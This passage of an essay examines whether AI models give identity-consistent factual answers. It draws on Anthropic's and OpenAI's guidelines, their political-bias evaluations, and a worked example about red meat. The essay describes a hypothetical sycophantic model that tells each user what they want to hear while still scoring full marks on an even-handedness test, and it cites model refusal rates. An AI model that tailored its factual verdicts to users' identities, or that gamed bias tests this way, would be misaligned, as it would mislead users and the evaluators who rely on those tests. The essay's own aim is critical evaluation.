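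A developer who optimises for users' trust could end up with false balance. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. That is probably a gain on questions of policy, but on questions of evidence, people may trust an evenly divided answer more even when it is less accurate.

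### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution contains two different standards. In a passage about political and social topics, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be accurate and comprehensive, and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". This condition depends on whether people agree rather than on the evidence itself. The passage doesn't specify whose consensus counts or how much space each perspective should get, so a reader could take it to support giving perspectives equal space on any disputed question.

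Anthropic's passage on honesty is closer to the evidence standard. It says Claude's confidence should match the evidence and sound reasoning, even if this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. For the peanut advice in 2005, the first passage might permit a single perspective because doctors appeared to agree, while the honesty passage would require Claude to mention how weak the supporting evidence was. The honesty passage should presumably take priority, because Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, whereas balance on controversial topics is a default that businesses using Claude can switch off for purposes such as debate practice.

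The honesty passage also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. An assistant would do this if it gave vegans the alarming true facts about bacon and gave meat eaters the reassuring ones.

Askell and colleagues suggest a useful exercise for difficult requests: Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and chooses the best policy for all of them. The exercise wouldn't reveal identity-consistent answers, because "I'm vegan. Is red meat harmful?" and "I eat meat every day. Is red meat harmful?" are different messages, and Claude could choose a separate policy for each. To detect the problem, Claude would have to imagine both groups together and check whether its answers to them contradict each other.

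For factual questions, OpenAI wants its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For topics with several perspectives, it wants them to present the best arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This combines the third and fourth standards, but OpenAI does not explain what to do when they conflict or whose acceptance counts. The general public, for example, may support a popular diet far more than the evidence warrants.

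The specification's section on sycophancy comes close to requiring the same verdict for every user. The factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance just to agree with the user's stated stance. These rules cover wording and stated opinions, but a user who writes "I'm vegan" has neither stated an opinion on red meat nor asked a slanted question. A separate section on fairness tells models to apply the same standards across similar situations, though it mainly concerns discrimination in decisions.

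OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) describes a later version of the document, which adds principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that a model's factual stance doesn't change unnoticed. On this reading, a user's stated diet shouldn't change the verdict, because it isn't an instruction.

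OpenAI's rules leave a small gap, however, because OpenAI classes the advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, and contextual cues or a user's history can override guidelines without an explicit request. Read literally, this might let a saved note about a user's diet affect how firmly a model states a conclusion. The rule against lying has higher authority and requires models to clarify uncertainty when needed, which should prevent the worst cases. OpenAI could close this gap with one sentence extending the sycophancy rule to identity labels.

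These documents describe intended behavior. To measure actual behavior, Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's specification (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). An automated grader scored each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so it provides little evidence about compliance with any single clause. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

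### How the two companies test for bias

Both companies have published tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about the Republican equivalent. Some pairs ask for a persuasive essay, others for a joke or an evaluation of the evidence.

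Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The second is whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, and the third is whether the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
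| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The models acknowledged the other side much less often. The two highest scorers, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, did so in 46% and 35% of their responses. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7% of requests.

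Readers might distrust a Claude model's grades of other Claude models, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

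The even-handedness measure rewards a version of equal space for each side. That is reasonable for healthcare policy, where both parties have serious arguments. Applying it unchanged to contested science would be a mistake, and applying it to settled science would be worse. A model that presented equally strong evidence for and against the safety of vaccines would score well, but only by overstating the evidence against it.

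OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason.

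On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores of the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero either. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that nearly a tenth of the political responses showed signs of bias.

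Timoneda criticises both tests for varying the slant of the prompt instead of the user, and for looking at only one exchange at a time. This matters because a thoroughly sycophantic model could do well on Anthropic's main measure. Suppose a model always makes the best case for whatever its user seems to believe. It writes three strong paragraphs when asked to defend the Democrats' plan, and three equally strong ones when asked to defend the Republicans' plan. It would get full marks for even-handedness while telling each user what they wanted to hear. The measure of opposing views might detect this, but Anthropic treats that measure as secondary.

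The companies can partly defend their tests, because charged wording is itself a cue to the user's politics and the second fault OpenAI tests for is a form of sycophancy. But OpenAI's test changes the question along with the wording. On one topic, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, and the charged conservative one is why so many young women are "brainwashed" against having children. If the answers differ, nobody can tell whether the model responded to the user or to the question. Asking the neutral question as each type of user would separate the two, and would also make the tests suitable for questions about diet.

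### An answer about red meat

Suppose a vegan and someone who eats meat every day both ask, "Is red meat harmful?" The sentences below might be a good answer.

| | Sentence | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Regularly eating processed meat, such as bacon, very probably raises the risk of bowel cancer. | Both |
| 2 | The increase is small: at 50 grams a day, about seven extra cases per 1,000 people over a lifetime. | Both |
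| 3 | Moderate amounts of unprocessed red meat may also do some harm, but that evidence is weaker and experts disagree about it. | Both |
| 4 | Many studies find more disease among people who eat more red meat, but those people often differ in other ways too, and trials of eating slightly less found little or no benefit. | Both |
| 5 | Many official guidelines advise limiting both kinds, while one expert panel advised adults to carry on as they are. | Both |
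| 6a | You don't eat meat, so this risk doesn't apply to you, but you do need vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified foods. | Vegan |
| 6b | If your daily meat includes bacon or ham, cutting down on those is the best-supported change, and you can weigh the small risk against how much you enjoy them. | Meat eater |

The first five sentences give the verdict, its certainty and the main reasons for it, so they stay identical. Reordering them wouldn't make anything false, but a fixed order prevents the assistant from opening with whichever point suits the user. The last sentence applies the first five to each person's life. The assistant could also vary its tone, offer one user a bean recipe and the other a smaller portion of steak, or explain a cohort study to someone who hasn't heard of one.

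Someone who wants equal space for both sides would complain that the answer leans towards harm and ask for a matching case for meat, perhaps about iron and protein. For processed meat and cancer, that would be false balance, since the nutrients in bacon don't count against the evidence that it causes cancer. The complaint is stronger for unprocessed meat, but the answer's fourth and fifth sentences already give the main reasons for doubt.

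Someone who favors silence would delete the first and third sentences and rewrite the second to describe an association. The user would then have accurate facts but wouldn't know what they show together.

People who go by expert acceptance would keep most of the answer but make the third sentence firmer. They could point out that the cancer agency calls red meat "probably carcinogenic" and that the Nordic review reached a similar conclusion. They might also mention the dissenting panel more briefly.

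People who go by evidence would disagree about "very probably" in the first sentence. Reviewers who follow GRADE strictly would object to it because the evidence comes mainly from observational studies, while scientists who also count laboratory findings would keep it. Both groups could accept the third sentence. Users learn about expert opinion from the fifth, but the verdict doesn't depend on it.

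Many people won't read six sentences, but an assistant can give the vegan and the meat eater the same answer in a form that fits on a phone screen: "Bacon very probably raises the risk of bowel cancer a little; for steak, the evidence is weaker and experts disagree." It should take particular care with short answers, because when there is room for only one fact, it can easily give the vegan the cancer warning and the meat eater the doubts.
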